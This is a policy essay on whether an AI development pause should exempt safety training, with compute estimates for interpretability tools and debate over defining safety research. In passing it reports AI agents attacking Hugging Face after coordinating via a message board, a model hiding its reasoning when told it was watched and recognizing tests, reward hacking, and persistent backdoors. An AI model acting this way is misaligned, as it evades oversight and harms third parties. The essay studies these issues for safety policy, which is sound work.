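*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to Google's Gemma 3 models. Some of its tools cover several layers at once, because a model can spread one concept over more than one layer. Others add a direct linear path from input to output, so the latents need not use capacity on the linear part of the MLP's computation. These changes made the reconstructions more accurate.

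### What the tools miss

Autoencoders have well-known faults. When researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the language model, it predicts text less well, so the reconstruction has lost something the model uses. McDougall and colleagues note that autoencoders also miss some concepts, including ones that a wider autoencoder finds. A single latent in a small autoencoder often splits into several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder, which makes it doubtful that either set of latents contains the model's real units. In small test models, autoencoders have merged independent concepts into one latent because this lowers the sparsity penalty.

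Board games allow a more direct check, because researchers know what a model must keep track of. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) cites a report that autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board-state features in a model trained on the game Othello. Researchers also have no agreed measure of a good autoencoder, and McDougall and colleagues write that they are less excited than before about researching new designs. This fits the AuditBench results, in which tools that read internal activity helped less than a simple method of sampling text. Even a good dictionary needs a person or program to interpret it, since such tools "don't speak for themselves", as Anthropic concedes in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

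Autoencoders can still be useful, but a regulator should not exempt them on the assumption that they reliably show what a model is doing. To find out when they fail, researchers also have to train and compare autoencoders with different widths, penalties and random seeds.

### The computation behind a suite of tools

Training a single autoencoder takes little compute. The smallest ones for Gemma 2 2B have 16,384 latents and, counting both matrices, about 75 million parameters. Lieberum and colleagues trained them on 4 billion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP by the usual formula. The widest have about a million latents and 4.8 billion parameters, more than the language model itself. Training one of these on 16 billion tokens takes about 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP, a twentieth of the MIRI draft's monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

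Much current research uses even less compute. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports results for a new kind of autoencoder trained on about 50 million tokens per run. Training an ordinary autoencoder with 16,384 latents on that many tokens would take around 2 × 10^16 FLOP.

A complete suite takes much more compute. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions with different penalties. Training the suite took more than 20 percent of the compute used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the suite took at least 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Google DeepMind (2024) puts the suite at about 15 percent of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. That model trained on about 8 trillion tokens, which gives about 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP for the suite.

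The second suite probably took a similar amount of compute or more. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it has over a trillion parameters in total and required about 110 petabytes of storage. If the average parameter trained on 8 billion tokens, as most did in the first suite, training took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, not counting the compute for producing the activations.

Producing activations can take more compute than training on them. Running Gemma 2 2B on 4 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, more than ten times as much as training its smallest autoencoder on the resulting activations. Lieberum and colleagues therefore stored the activations and reused them for many autoencoders. A FLOP rule would have to specify whether this preparatory work counts even though it does not change the language model.

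Whether a suite needs approval under the MIRI draft depends on what counts as one run. Each autoencoder is far below the monitored threshold, but the first suite as a single project is about six times above it. As with the 45 Pythia repetitions, an inspector could treat 2,000 autoencoders with different widths and penalties as one large search over settings. This would affect outside researchers less than it seems, because they can download existing suites. A suite also works only for the models it was trained on, so a pause that prevented new large models would reduce the demand for new suites.

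### Whether an auxiliary tool is an AI model

If a FLOP rule covers the training of any neural network, it covers autoencoders. They have parameters, which researchers adjust by the same method and on the same chips as a language model's. But an autoencoder only takes in activations from one site in one model and returns an approximation of them. It cannot converse or act, and it has no use without that model. There is little reason to restrict it under a pause intended to prevent dangerous capabilities.

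Legislators could exclude auxiliary networks from the definition of training, but the exclusion would need careful wording. A transcoder approximates part of a language model, so an engineer could substitute it for that part. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned some of their tools while the tools were connected to Gemma 3, to keep the model's predictions close to the originals. Researchers make many model organisms by adding a small set of parameters to a model, and those parameters could also pass as auxiliary. If the law exempted everything that a developer called auxiliary, the developer could add large trainable parts to a frozen model, improve it considerably, and claim to have trained no AI model.

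A narrower exclusion might cover a tool only if it outputs activations rather than text, and only if the language model never runs with it outside of tests. This wording is invented for illustration. The exclusion would cover ordinary autoencoders and transcoders, whose makers could comply without changing how they work.

It would not cover one of the most useful tools of 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to train language models to explain activations in plain English. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied, one of them cut off after the layer that produces the activations. The complete copy receives a list of activations and writes a description, and the shortened copy tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. After some fine-tuning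 on summaries, reinforcement learning rewards the complete copy for descriptions that let the shortened copy reconstruct the activations accurately. The trained pairs recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

Anthropic used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, including Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested the model was treating the user as a native speaker of the language it answered in. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The descriptions also contain made-up details, such as names that never occur in the text, so researchers look for themes that recur across neighboring tokens and check them by other means.

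In legal terms, this is post-training of a language model, and the resulting tool writes text. It may also be the interpretability tool most likely to reach a FLOP limit. Including text generation, training both copies takes roughly 12 operations per parameter for each token of description. At 200 tokens per description, researchers could train on about 60 million descriptions for a 70-billion-parameter model before reaching 10^22 FLOP, but only about 4 million for a trillion-parameter model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain takes many times more computation. Developers who want such a tool for their largest models might therefore need approval.

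### Pretraining a model that is easier to read

All these tools try to untangle a network after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent the tangle by training models with few connections. In an ordinary language model, almost every parameter is nonzero, so each neuron has thousands of connections. The team pretrained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest parameters in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero.

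They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as predicting whether quoted text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a fixed level. The remaining part, the circuit, was on average about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 connections. Removing only the circuit badly damaged the model's performance.

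The researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake. One model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a long enough list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is better evidence than the size of the circuits, because a circuit found in a readable model let the researchers predict a failure in models not built to be readable.

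Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability. They could not keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge. Gao and colleagues do not expect such models ever to match the leading commercial ones. As a partial substitute, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate between its activations and those of an existing ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other type.

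Existing experiments of this kind are small. Most of the models had eight layers and about 400 million parameters, including zeros, and would have had to train on about 4 trillion tokens to reach 10^22 FLOP. If an official applied the formula only to nonzero parameters, the estimate for the sparsest models could be 1,000 times too low, because the chips still multiply by the zeros.

Later studies have reused these models or trained small new ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) used models that others had trained. It reports that researchers can explain a substantial share of the nonzero parameters one at a time, which they cannot do in ordinary models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) required new training, with five levels of sparsity, three random seeds and 5 billion tokens per supervised run.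 Training even a billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take only 3 × 10^19 FLOP.

Gao and colleagues would next like to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3. If the largest took 100 to 1,000 times GPT-3's computation, it would need between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That estimate is probably too high, because training has become more efficient since 2020. If the computation needed for a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year for five years, the range drops to between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Even then, the run would need approval under the MIRI draft and might exceed its strict threshold. Without the efficiency gains, it would also exceed the 10^25 FLOP limits in the other proposals.

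### How much a pause would stop

| Work | New training | Estimated FLOP | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens, including comparison of checkpoints | none | no training to count | free |
| Widest autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B | auxiliary network | 4.6 × 10^20 | free |
| First Gemma Scope suite, counted as one run | over 2,000 auxiliary networks | 6 × 10^22 | needs approval |
| Weight-sparse model at the level of GPT-3 | new language model | 10^23 to 3 × 10^26 | needs approval or prohibited |

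Even without an exemption, the FLOP limits in the MIRI draft would stop little current interpretability research. Of the 2026 studies described here, only the work on natural language autoencoders might have needed approval for a single run, because it involved commercial models whose size is not public. Limits that start at 10^25 FLOP would probably stop almost nothing except a very large weight-sparse model. A general exemption for interpretability would therefore mostly permit what the limits already allow. A narrow exemption could focus on large suites, tools that are themselves language models, and readable models larger than today's.

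Other parts of a pause could do more harm. A ban on research that makes training more efficient might cover interpretability findings that help developers improve their models, even findings from small experiments. Under the Berkeley professors' hardwired pause, researchers would need access to a scientific preserve to train even the smallest autoencoder, and perhaps to calculate the derivatives for a Jacobian lens, although the MIRI draft restricts neither.

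## What continued safety training is worth during a pause

An exemption from the MIRI draft's FLOP limits would mainly help large pretraining experiments, very long reinforcement learning runs and big suites of tools. The argument for permitting them depends on three claims: that a pause is worthwhile largely because of the safety progress researchers make during it, that an important part of this progress requires new training, and that researchers cannot get the same results from existing models or from runs below the limit. If any of these claims is false, a government would lose little by refusing the exemption.

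### What the time is for

In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are very different, and he now believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers use it to advance alignment. According to The Indian Express, in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants the time for "operational excellence", alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluating models.

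However, Amodei is defending a slowdown that he explicitly says would not halt training. Companies would keep making models and could test each new alignment method on them. In a binding pause, the same year or two might bring less progress unless safety training continued.

For a short pause, much of the benefit seems to depend on safety research. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023) reviews a debate among people who all considered AI dangerous but disagreed about pausing it. One worry was that chips would keep improving during a six-month pause, so companies would afterwards make in one jump the progress they would otherwise have made gradually. Another was that the most cautious companies would lose ground to the others. The only benefit weighed against these worries was time to learn how to control AI and to prepare for it socially and politically. If safety research also stopped,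 the pause would provide time only for the social and political preparation.

A longer pause has more uses. Scher and colleagues write that, besides preventing a loss of control, a halt would help against mass unemployment, misuse, concentration of power and instability between states. They add that people who don't worry about misaligned AI might support it for those reasons. In his introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, the economist Noah Smith mentions better security around biological laboratories. None of these benefits requires training a model. If unemployment were the main reason for a pause, a ban on safety training would take away almost none of the pause's value.

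Scher and colleagues also think that a halt may have to last for decades. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Over decades, a slow approval procedure seems like a minor nuisance, since a six-month wait takes up a quarter of a two-year pause but only a sixtieth of a thirty-year one.

But research also affects when the pause can end. The conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the restrictions include an alignment field that has solved problems for years and a consensus about which methods work on superhuman AI. If everyone is waiting for research results, a six-month delay in that research extends the restrictions by six months, and the public waits that much longer for the benefits of better AI.

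The pause might also end before the research is finished. Scher and colleagues concede that a covert project could defeat the agreement, and that world leaders might then consider building superhuman AI themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year and that alignment research needs ten years. The chance that the pause lasts long enough is then 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. If slow approvals stretch the research to eleven years, the chance falls to about 57 percent. Whether avoiding that loss of three percentage points justifies an exemption depends on how much the exemption would raise the chance of disaster.

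The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, discusses the same problem in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. Carlsmith thinks restraint is difficult partly because it should still allow the alignment research it is meant to buy time for. A complete shutdown of AI development avoids this difficulty only by giving up that research. He also disagrees with advocates who want the safety community to drop technical work and campaign almost exclusively for restraint. He thinks the technical work is worthwhile even if alignment turns out to be hard.

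### How much of the progress requires training

Much of what people would do with more time requires no training. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Drake Thomas, who also works at Anthropic and gives a longer list than Amodei's. Thomas would like to build up independent auditors for AI companies, investigate individual incidents in depth, work out how to govern superhuman AI, and prepare society for biological threats. People can do all of this with models that are already trained, or without using models.

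Thomas also wants much better interpretability, stronger mechanisms for controlling AI, automated alignment research, and a better science of how AI behavior develops. Training plays a larger part in these. The last probably needs it most, because researchers can see what a finished model does but not which part of its training caused that behavior.

The items on Amodei's list also vary in how much they depend on training. Operational excellence mostly requires better security and monitoring. Testing and interpretability mostly use finished models, except when researchers train model organisms or auxiliary tools. Alignment work depends on training most directly, because it aims to change how a model behaves, and developers do that mainly by training it.

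An incident in July 2026 shows when safety research is hard to do without training. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mowshowitz, it emerged only afterwards that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board. Investigators can read the messages and question the models without training anything. But to find out whether the board taught the agents to cooperate on attacks that nobody had asked for, OpenAI would have to repeat the training without it and compare the results.

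Such a repetition might well exceed the limits in the MIRI draft, which caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP. If generating text counts toward that cap, a model with a trillion parameters could have about 12 billion tokens of reinforcement learning, and months of commercial training may involve far more. OpenAI could imitate the run with a smaller model and less compute, but this would answer the question only if small models respond to a message board the way large ones do.

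### Which findings carry over from small models to large ones

The most encouraging evidence is about repairing flaws in models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to counter flaws such as deception and flattery. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents used to develop them.

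For research on pretraining, a factor of 4.7 in model size is small. Developers usually increase the training data in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model with 4.7 times as many parameters would take about 4.7², or 22, times as much computation to train. A group that trained a model with 10^22 FLOP, the most that the MIRI draft allows without approval, could apply its findings with some confidence to models trained with up to about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP. If data and parameters grow in the same proportion, the findings would have to carry over to models with at least 30 times as many parameters to apply to GPT-4, let alone its successors.

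Researchers who fine-tune do not face this gap, because they can start from a large model that someone else has trained. They can also compare model sizes directly, and these comparisons show that some findings change with scale, though not always in the same direction. In Golechha and colleagues' replication, the larger Olmo model was about half as misaligned as the smaller one after learning to cheat, but documents about cheating were enough on their own to make the larger models noticeably more misaligned. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, backdoors survived safety training best in the largest models.

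These results are a good reason not to rely on small models alone, but a weaker reason for an exemption, because Golechha and colleagues got theirs from published models, using an amount of training that the MIRI draft would almost certainly allow without approval.

For questions about pretraining, the limit determines how large a model researchers can study. At a common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the formula from the first section becomes

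C = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

A group with 10^22 FLOP can therefore train a model of about 9 billion parameters. With 10^24 FLOP it can train one of about 90 billion, and with 10^25 FLOP, the lowest limit in the other proposals, one of about 290 billion.

Anyone could rediscover some effects during a pause without asking for approval. For example, the effect of term frequency that Biderman and colleagues found first appears at 2.8 billion parameters, and repeating the training of that Pythia model would take about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, well within the range that needs no approval. By the same formula, researchers would need approval to find an effect that first appears at 20 billion parameters, and under the MIRI draft they could not legally pretrain a model to look for one that first appears at 200 billion. Nobody knows how many effects first appear at these larger sizes. This uncertainty is the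 best argument for letting some safety groups pretrain above the monitored threshold, but it is a much weaker argument against a limit of 10^25 FLOP.

Some behavior seems to require a very capable model. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports on safety tests of Astra, a model that OpenAI released in 2026. Astra could tell that it was being tested about half the time. When the testers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, it wrote much less there. Researchers cannot study this in a small model that never recognizes a test unless they train the behavior into it, and then they cannot be sure it works the same way.

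But Astra already exists. As Rodriguez points out, companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and researchers could keep studying the models they have. OpenAI could keep prompting Astra, recording its activations and fine-tuning it within the limits. Outside researchers can do less because OpenAI does not share the model's parameters. Permission to train would not give them access, but a government could require OpenAI to provide it during a pause without authorizing any new training runs.

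Amodei wants more time because he considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, researchers could work productively for a year or two without pretraining anything large, which weakens the argument for an exemption. Over several decades, they would probably exhaust what today's models can teach them and need new ones to test their theories. But a pause that long would leave time to review each project, so delay would do the least harm when the need for new pretraining is greatest, at least as long as the pause holds.

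### The 2023 objection that a pause would hold alignment research back

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would make alignment research worse. She reasoned that researchers improve their methods by trying them on real systems and correcting what fails. A pause would limit them to testing on models like GPT-4 or weaker ones, so they could not tell whether their methods still worked on more capable models. She pointed to the years before large language models, when alignment researchers had little to experiment on and, in her view, achieved little.

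Astral Codex Ten describes a "surgical pause", whose supporters agree that alignment research goes better with more advanced models. They conclude that a pause should come as late as possible, just before AI becomes dangerous. If Western companies were about to create dangerous AI and China was two years behind, the companies would pause for slightly less than two years. Alignment researchers would then have the best models that could safely be made, and nobody would overtake the companies that had paused.

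A safety exemption does little to meet Belrose's objection. The participants broadly understood a pause as a ban on models above some limit, such as the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, so researchers could have trained smaller models without an exemption. They would have lacked the next generation of large models, but building those is what a pause is meant to prevent. Her argument supports a later pause, or no pause, more than a pause with an exemption for safety training.

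Supporters of a late pause have to know when the danger is close, and they admit that they might not. Scher and colleagues see this uncertainty as a reason to stop early and set conservative limits. They also argue that once a company has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, governments have to control how people use it as well as what people train, which would require much more invasive measures.

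Amodei's view that models have changed since 2023 suggests a different reply to Belrose's objection. If a pause began now, researchers would have models that can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so they could observe many of the failures that worry them. The objection is therefore weaker than it was, but someone could raise it again in any year, because today's models may turn out to be as poor a guide to superhuman AI as GPT-4 was to today's models.

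Scher and colleagues believe that much harder alignment problems will probably appear only at levels of capability where humanity could not recover from a failure. They and Belrose agree that lessons from weaker models may not hold for stronger ones. But Belrose wants developers to advance gradually and fix problems as they appear, while Scher and colleagues do not want anyone to build models at those levels until researchers have good reason to expect the attempt to succeed.

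The disagreement depends on whether serious problems first appear in a form that people can survive and learn from. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that they do. By Amodei's account, it hurt no one, did minimal economic damage, and persuaded him and others to take misaligned agents more seriously. But OpenAI had trained models for months without noticing the message board, which is less reassuring, and Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

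### Automated alignment researchers

All these arguments assume that people do the research. Chen and colleagues tested how far AI agents can do it instead. They built the agents on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to reduce one flaw at a time in a target model.

They chose flaws that already have public tests. MASK, for example, measures deception, and HarmBench measures how often jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules, work on a model. The agents could therefore work by hill climbing, which means training the target model in some way, checking its score, changing the method, and keeping whatever improves the result. The agents also have to preserve the model's general abilities, since a model that refuses every request would score very well on HarmBench but be useless.

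The agents significantly reduced all ten flaws that Chen and colleagues assigned them. To check that the agents had not merely trained the target model to pass one test, the researchers tried the finished methods on a benchmark they had held back. They also ran longer audits with Petri, a tool that probes a model over many turns of conversation. The improvements persisted in both.

It is less clear how much this tells us about alignment research in general. Chen and colleagues contrast their tasks with problems that nobody has a reliable way to score, such as supervising AI on work that people cannot check or getting a model to reveal what it knows. Their limited comparison of agents with 28 human researchers cannot show whether agents match people on such problems, because the study covers only flaws that researchers can already measure.

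Even so, automation increases the value of permission to train. Carlsmith calls human alignment researchers "too scarce and slow", and a shortage of people limits how many experiments a safety group can design and supervise. If agents can do this work, the group will be limited by computation or legal permission before it runs out of ideas. More work could also be done during a pause of the same length, since a thousand agents can run far more experiments in a year than a small team can.

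The number of training runs would rise accordingly. If a laboratory has 50 agents and each fine-tunes a model four times a day, it does 73,000 runs a year. If each run takes 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, as estimated earlier for an AuditBench model, it is far below the MIRI draft's monitored threshold. Together, the runs use 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the strict threshold. If officials spent one hour on each run, this laboratory alone would need about 40 of them working full-time.

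An agent that keeps adjusting its method in response to a score is doing something very similar to a large search over settings, which the draft counts as a single run. An inspector could therefore read the definition to mean that the laboratory's year of work is 73,000 runs that need no permission, or a few very large runs that need approval or are illegal. A class authorization could settle this by setting one limit for each run and another for a project's annual total, but no proposal contains such a rule.

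Scher and colleagues doubt that automating alignment research would make a short pause sufficient. Automating this research was the aim of a team that OpenAI has since disbanded, and it is still a focus of Anthropic's alignment researchers. Scher and colleagues say such a plan might work with much more caution than the field shows today, but they would not be confident in it and call it an irresponsible gamble. The first AI systems able to do general research may not be able to align superhuman AI quickly, and more capable ones would have a better chance but would also be more dangerous to create. The early systems may also be misaligned or hard to control, and it would be difficult to know whether they were.

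A pause would make the first of these problems worse. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before anyone creates systems that could automate AI research, and those systems would make the best automated alignment researchers. A laboratory would have to rely on agents at the level of Claude Opus 4.8 or whatever else existed when the pause began. It could run more of them for longer but not replace them with better ones. No one knows whether many years of work by such agents could make up for what they individually lack.

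*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automating alignment research could be dangerous even if the agents do not sabotage anything. Alignment research includes many vague tasks whose results are hard to check, such as judging whether a collection of experiments shows that a new model is safe. Agents could make systematic errors in these tasks that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. The developers would then have a convincing but critically flawed safety case, and would train the next model believing they had solved the problem. This is worse than finding no solution, because developers who know they have failed can still choose not to train it.

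Hill climbing is an obvious way for such errors to arise. An agent that trains a model to do better on a deception benchmark might be teaching it to recognize the benchmark rather than to deceive less. Chen and colleagues guard against this with tests kept out of training, but this works less well on a model like Astra, which can often tell when it is being tested. A regulator who authorized automated safety training could therefore require that people outside the laboratory design the final tests and that the agents never see them.

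## Can safety training be told apart from capability training?

Before a regulator can authorize safety training, whether people or AI agents carry it out, someone has to define it. The regulator must be able to apply the definition before the run starts, using evidence that an outsider can inspect. Researchers have distinguished safety training from capability training by the researcher's purpose, the method, the resulting model, or the expected effect on the field. Under all four criteria, training a sparse autoencoder for an old model would count as safety training, and a huge pretraining run for a new commercial chatbot would count as capability training, but the criteria give different results for much of the work in between.

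### Four places to draw the line

Under a definition by purpose, a run is safety research if the researcher mainly wants to make AI safe. Ngo argues against this definition in *Defining alignment research*. A commenter defends it on the grounds that people usually state their motives but can hardly judge the long-term impact of their own work. Ngo replies with two awkward cases. First, he would bet that some people train Anthropic's largest models in order to study alignment on them, which would make a frontier training run safety research by this definition. Second, a scientist who is simply curious about how networks work would not be doing safety research, even if the results were very useful for it.

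Only the researcher has direct evidence of purpose. An official can read research plans, grant applications and internal messages, but a pause would give people a reason to write whatever earns a permit. The commenter meant the definition as advice to people choosing what to work on, and agrees that grantmakers should judge the proposal instead. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) catalogs 28 ways to check compliance and suggests that high-risk organizations register their research plans in advance. Registration would commit a group to a description of its work, though it would not reveal anyone's motive. If a forbidden experiment were then discovered, either the authority misjudged the plan or the group evaded registration, which would be hard to excuse.

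A definition by method depends on how the group trains the model. The MIRI draft uses this approach in its list of approved methods for runs between the two thresholds. Scher and colleagues would treat a new method as evidence that someone had done forbidden research. Inspectors would need the training code, the data and the logs. Scher and colleagues would have an AI program read the code and report only whether it had found a new training algorithm, so that inspectors don't have to see a company's secrets. The inspectors would still want proof that the program had read all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

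Method is the easiest of the four to check in advance, but a list of approved methods wouldn't separate safety training from capability training. The list would include reinforcement learning, which can make a model more honest or better at breaking into computers. It would also exclude new techniques, so a group that had invented a new way to train honest models would fail the check, even though much of the purpose of a pause is to allow time for such inventions.

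A regulator could judge the model that training produces instead of the training process. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends that researchers measure how much their method advances a safety goal and how it affects general capability, and claim a safety advance only if the balance between the two has improved. Any evaluator with access to the models before and after training could repeat these measurements.

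Evaluating a model's capabilities requires the finished model, so a regulator who wants to decide before training has to extrapolate from a small pilot. Scher points out that researchers still have no strong basis for predicting how changes in training will affect capability. Even after training, a low capability score is weak evidence that the run was harmless, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested and no test can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

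The criterion that should ultimately matter in a pause is the expected effect on the field, meaning whether the results will help people control AI more than they help people build it. It is also the hardest to check, because the best available evidence is a forecast from a panel of experts, which nobody can verify on the day of the decision. Ngo argues that important discoveries tend to connect distant subjects in ways that become clear only during the work. Experts also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Those who consider it very hard tend to regard most existing safety research as useless or harmful.

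Ngo expects research to be more valuable for alignment if it studies a model's worst behavior rather than its average performance, and if it tries to explain the thinking behind that behavior. He would not count every attempt to understand deep learning, since he expects most research on optimizers to produce better optimizers. An official could check a proposal for these two traits, but would need help from experts, who would sometimes disagree.

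### Five hard cases

Learning from human feedback is the oldest of the disputed cases. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use it to grade the language model's answers during reinforcement learning. In the classic example, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, human judges preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The training did not give the smaller model the larger one's knowledge. Whether it made the smaller model more capable depends on whether capability means what a model knows or how useful it is to people.

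*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* describes training models on user preferences as a predictable source of capability spillover, because users prefer smarter models and so training for their preferences is partly training for intelligence. It suggests teaching models more lasting values, such as honesty and friendship, instead of preferences about tasks. But Ngo notes that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has defended the work that developed the technique.

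Training against reward hacking aims to stop models from passing programming tests without solving the problem, as the models in Golechha and colleagues' replication learned to do. Developers can repair the tests, add a second grader that looks for cheating, or penalize cheating directly. A company that sells a programming assistant wants the same result, since customers have no use for code that only appears to work. Scher lists high-quality reinforcement learning environments among the data that advance capability, and a grader that can't be fooled is an important part of such an environment. Training against cheating lowers measured capability on a benchmark that counts cheats as successes, but may raise it on one that counts only real solutions.

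Model organisms are hard to classify because making them realistic can require capability training. Suppose a group wants to know whether a model with a hidden aim would sabotage a long software project. The open model it starts from gives up after a few steps, so the group first trains it to be a better agent and then plants the aim. The purpose is safety, but the first step is ordinary capability training. The finished model is more capable and less safe than the original, so a definition based on results would not count this as safety training. Yet if the group used a published method to train the agent skills and deleted the model afterwards, the field would gain no new capability.

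Removing dangerous knowledge means filtering texts about, say, the production of pathogens out of the training data and pretraining a model on the rest. Developers use similar filters to remove badly written text, which makes models better, so the method alone does not distinguish safety training from capability training. The filtered model should be less capable in one dangerous field than a model trained the same way without the filter, and about equally capable elsewhere. However, like any newly pretrained model, it might be more capable than all earlier models. A regulator could address this by requiring the research group to repeat a published model's training, with the filter as the only change.

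Finally, developers can train a model to write a chain of thought that people can follow and that contains the real reasons for its answer. This helps overseers spot a plan to cheat, but it also helps engineers see why the model keeps failing at geometry. The training uses the same reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason. The result is also hard to score, since a tidy explanation may have little to do with what the network computed, and an overseer who trusts it would be worse off than one with a messy but accurate log.

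| Case | Purpose | Method | Model produced | Effect on the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | safety or product, depending on the group | serves both | safer and more useful | largely capability, disputed |
| Training against reward hacking | usually safety | serves both | safer, perhaps more capable | both |
| Model organism with stronger agent skills | safety | capability, then a planted flaw | more capable, less safe | safety, if the recipe is old and the model stays inside |
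| Removing dangerous knowledge | safety | serves both | safer than an unfiltered twin | mostly safety |
| Training for readable reasoning | safety | serves both | safer if the reasoning is genuine | both |

These verdicts are judgments, and a regulator could dispute several of them. But nearly every case would pass the purpose test, and the method test barely distinguishes the cases. The purpose and result tests give opposite verdicts for the model organism. Only the removal of dangerous knowledge passes the purpose, result and effect tests, because it has a natural counterpart for comparison.

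Many projects fit neither category. Ngo points out that most machine learning research improves performance in a narrow area and is unlikely to generalize far. If a permit system made every applicant choose between "safety" and "capability", many would have to pick a label that doesn't fit their project.

### How closely safety scores follow capability

If safety training can make a model more capable, the reverse may also hold, and more capable models may score better on safety tests without any safety work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how often this happens. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to the same average and spread. Then they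 calculated the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The list of weights is the first principal component, PC₁, and it turns each row into a single number:

capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)_i

This number captured about 71 percent of the variation in the whole table, so models that did well on one benchmark mostly did well on the others.

Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by this score and again by each safety benchmark, and compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, it is

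ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

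| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | answers questions about long texts, a task from research on supervising stronger AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treats social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
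| Jailbreaks written by people | refuses harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks rose closely with capability. A developer could raise those scores by training a larger model and advertise the gain as safety progress, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. More capable models tended to do worse on the benchmarks at the bottom of the table, so a developer who improves those scores has probably done something other than make the model more capable.

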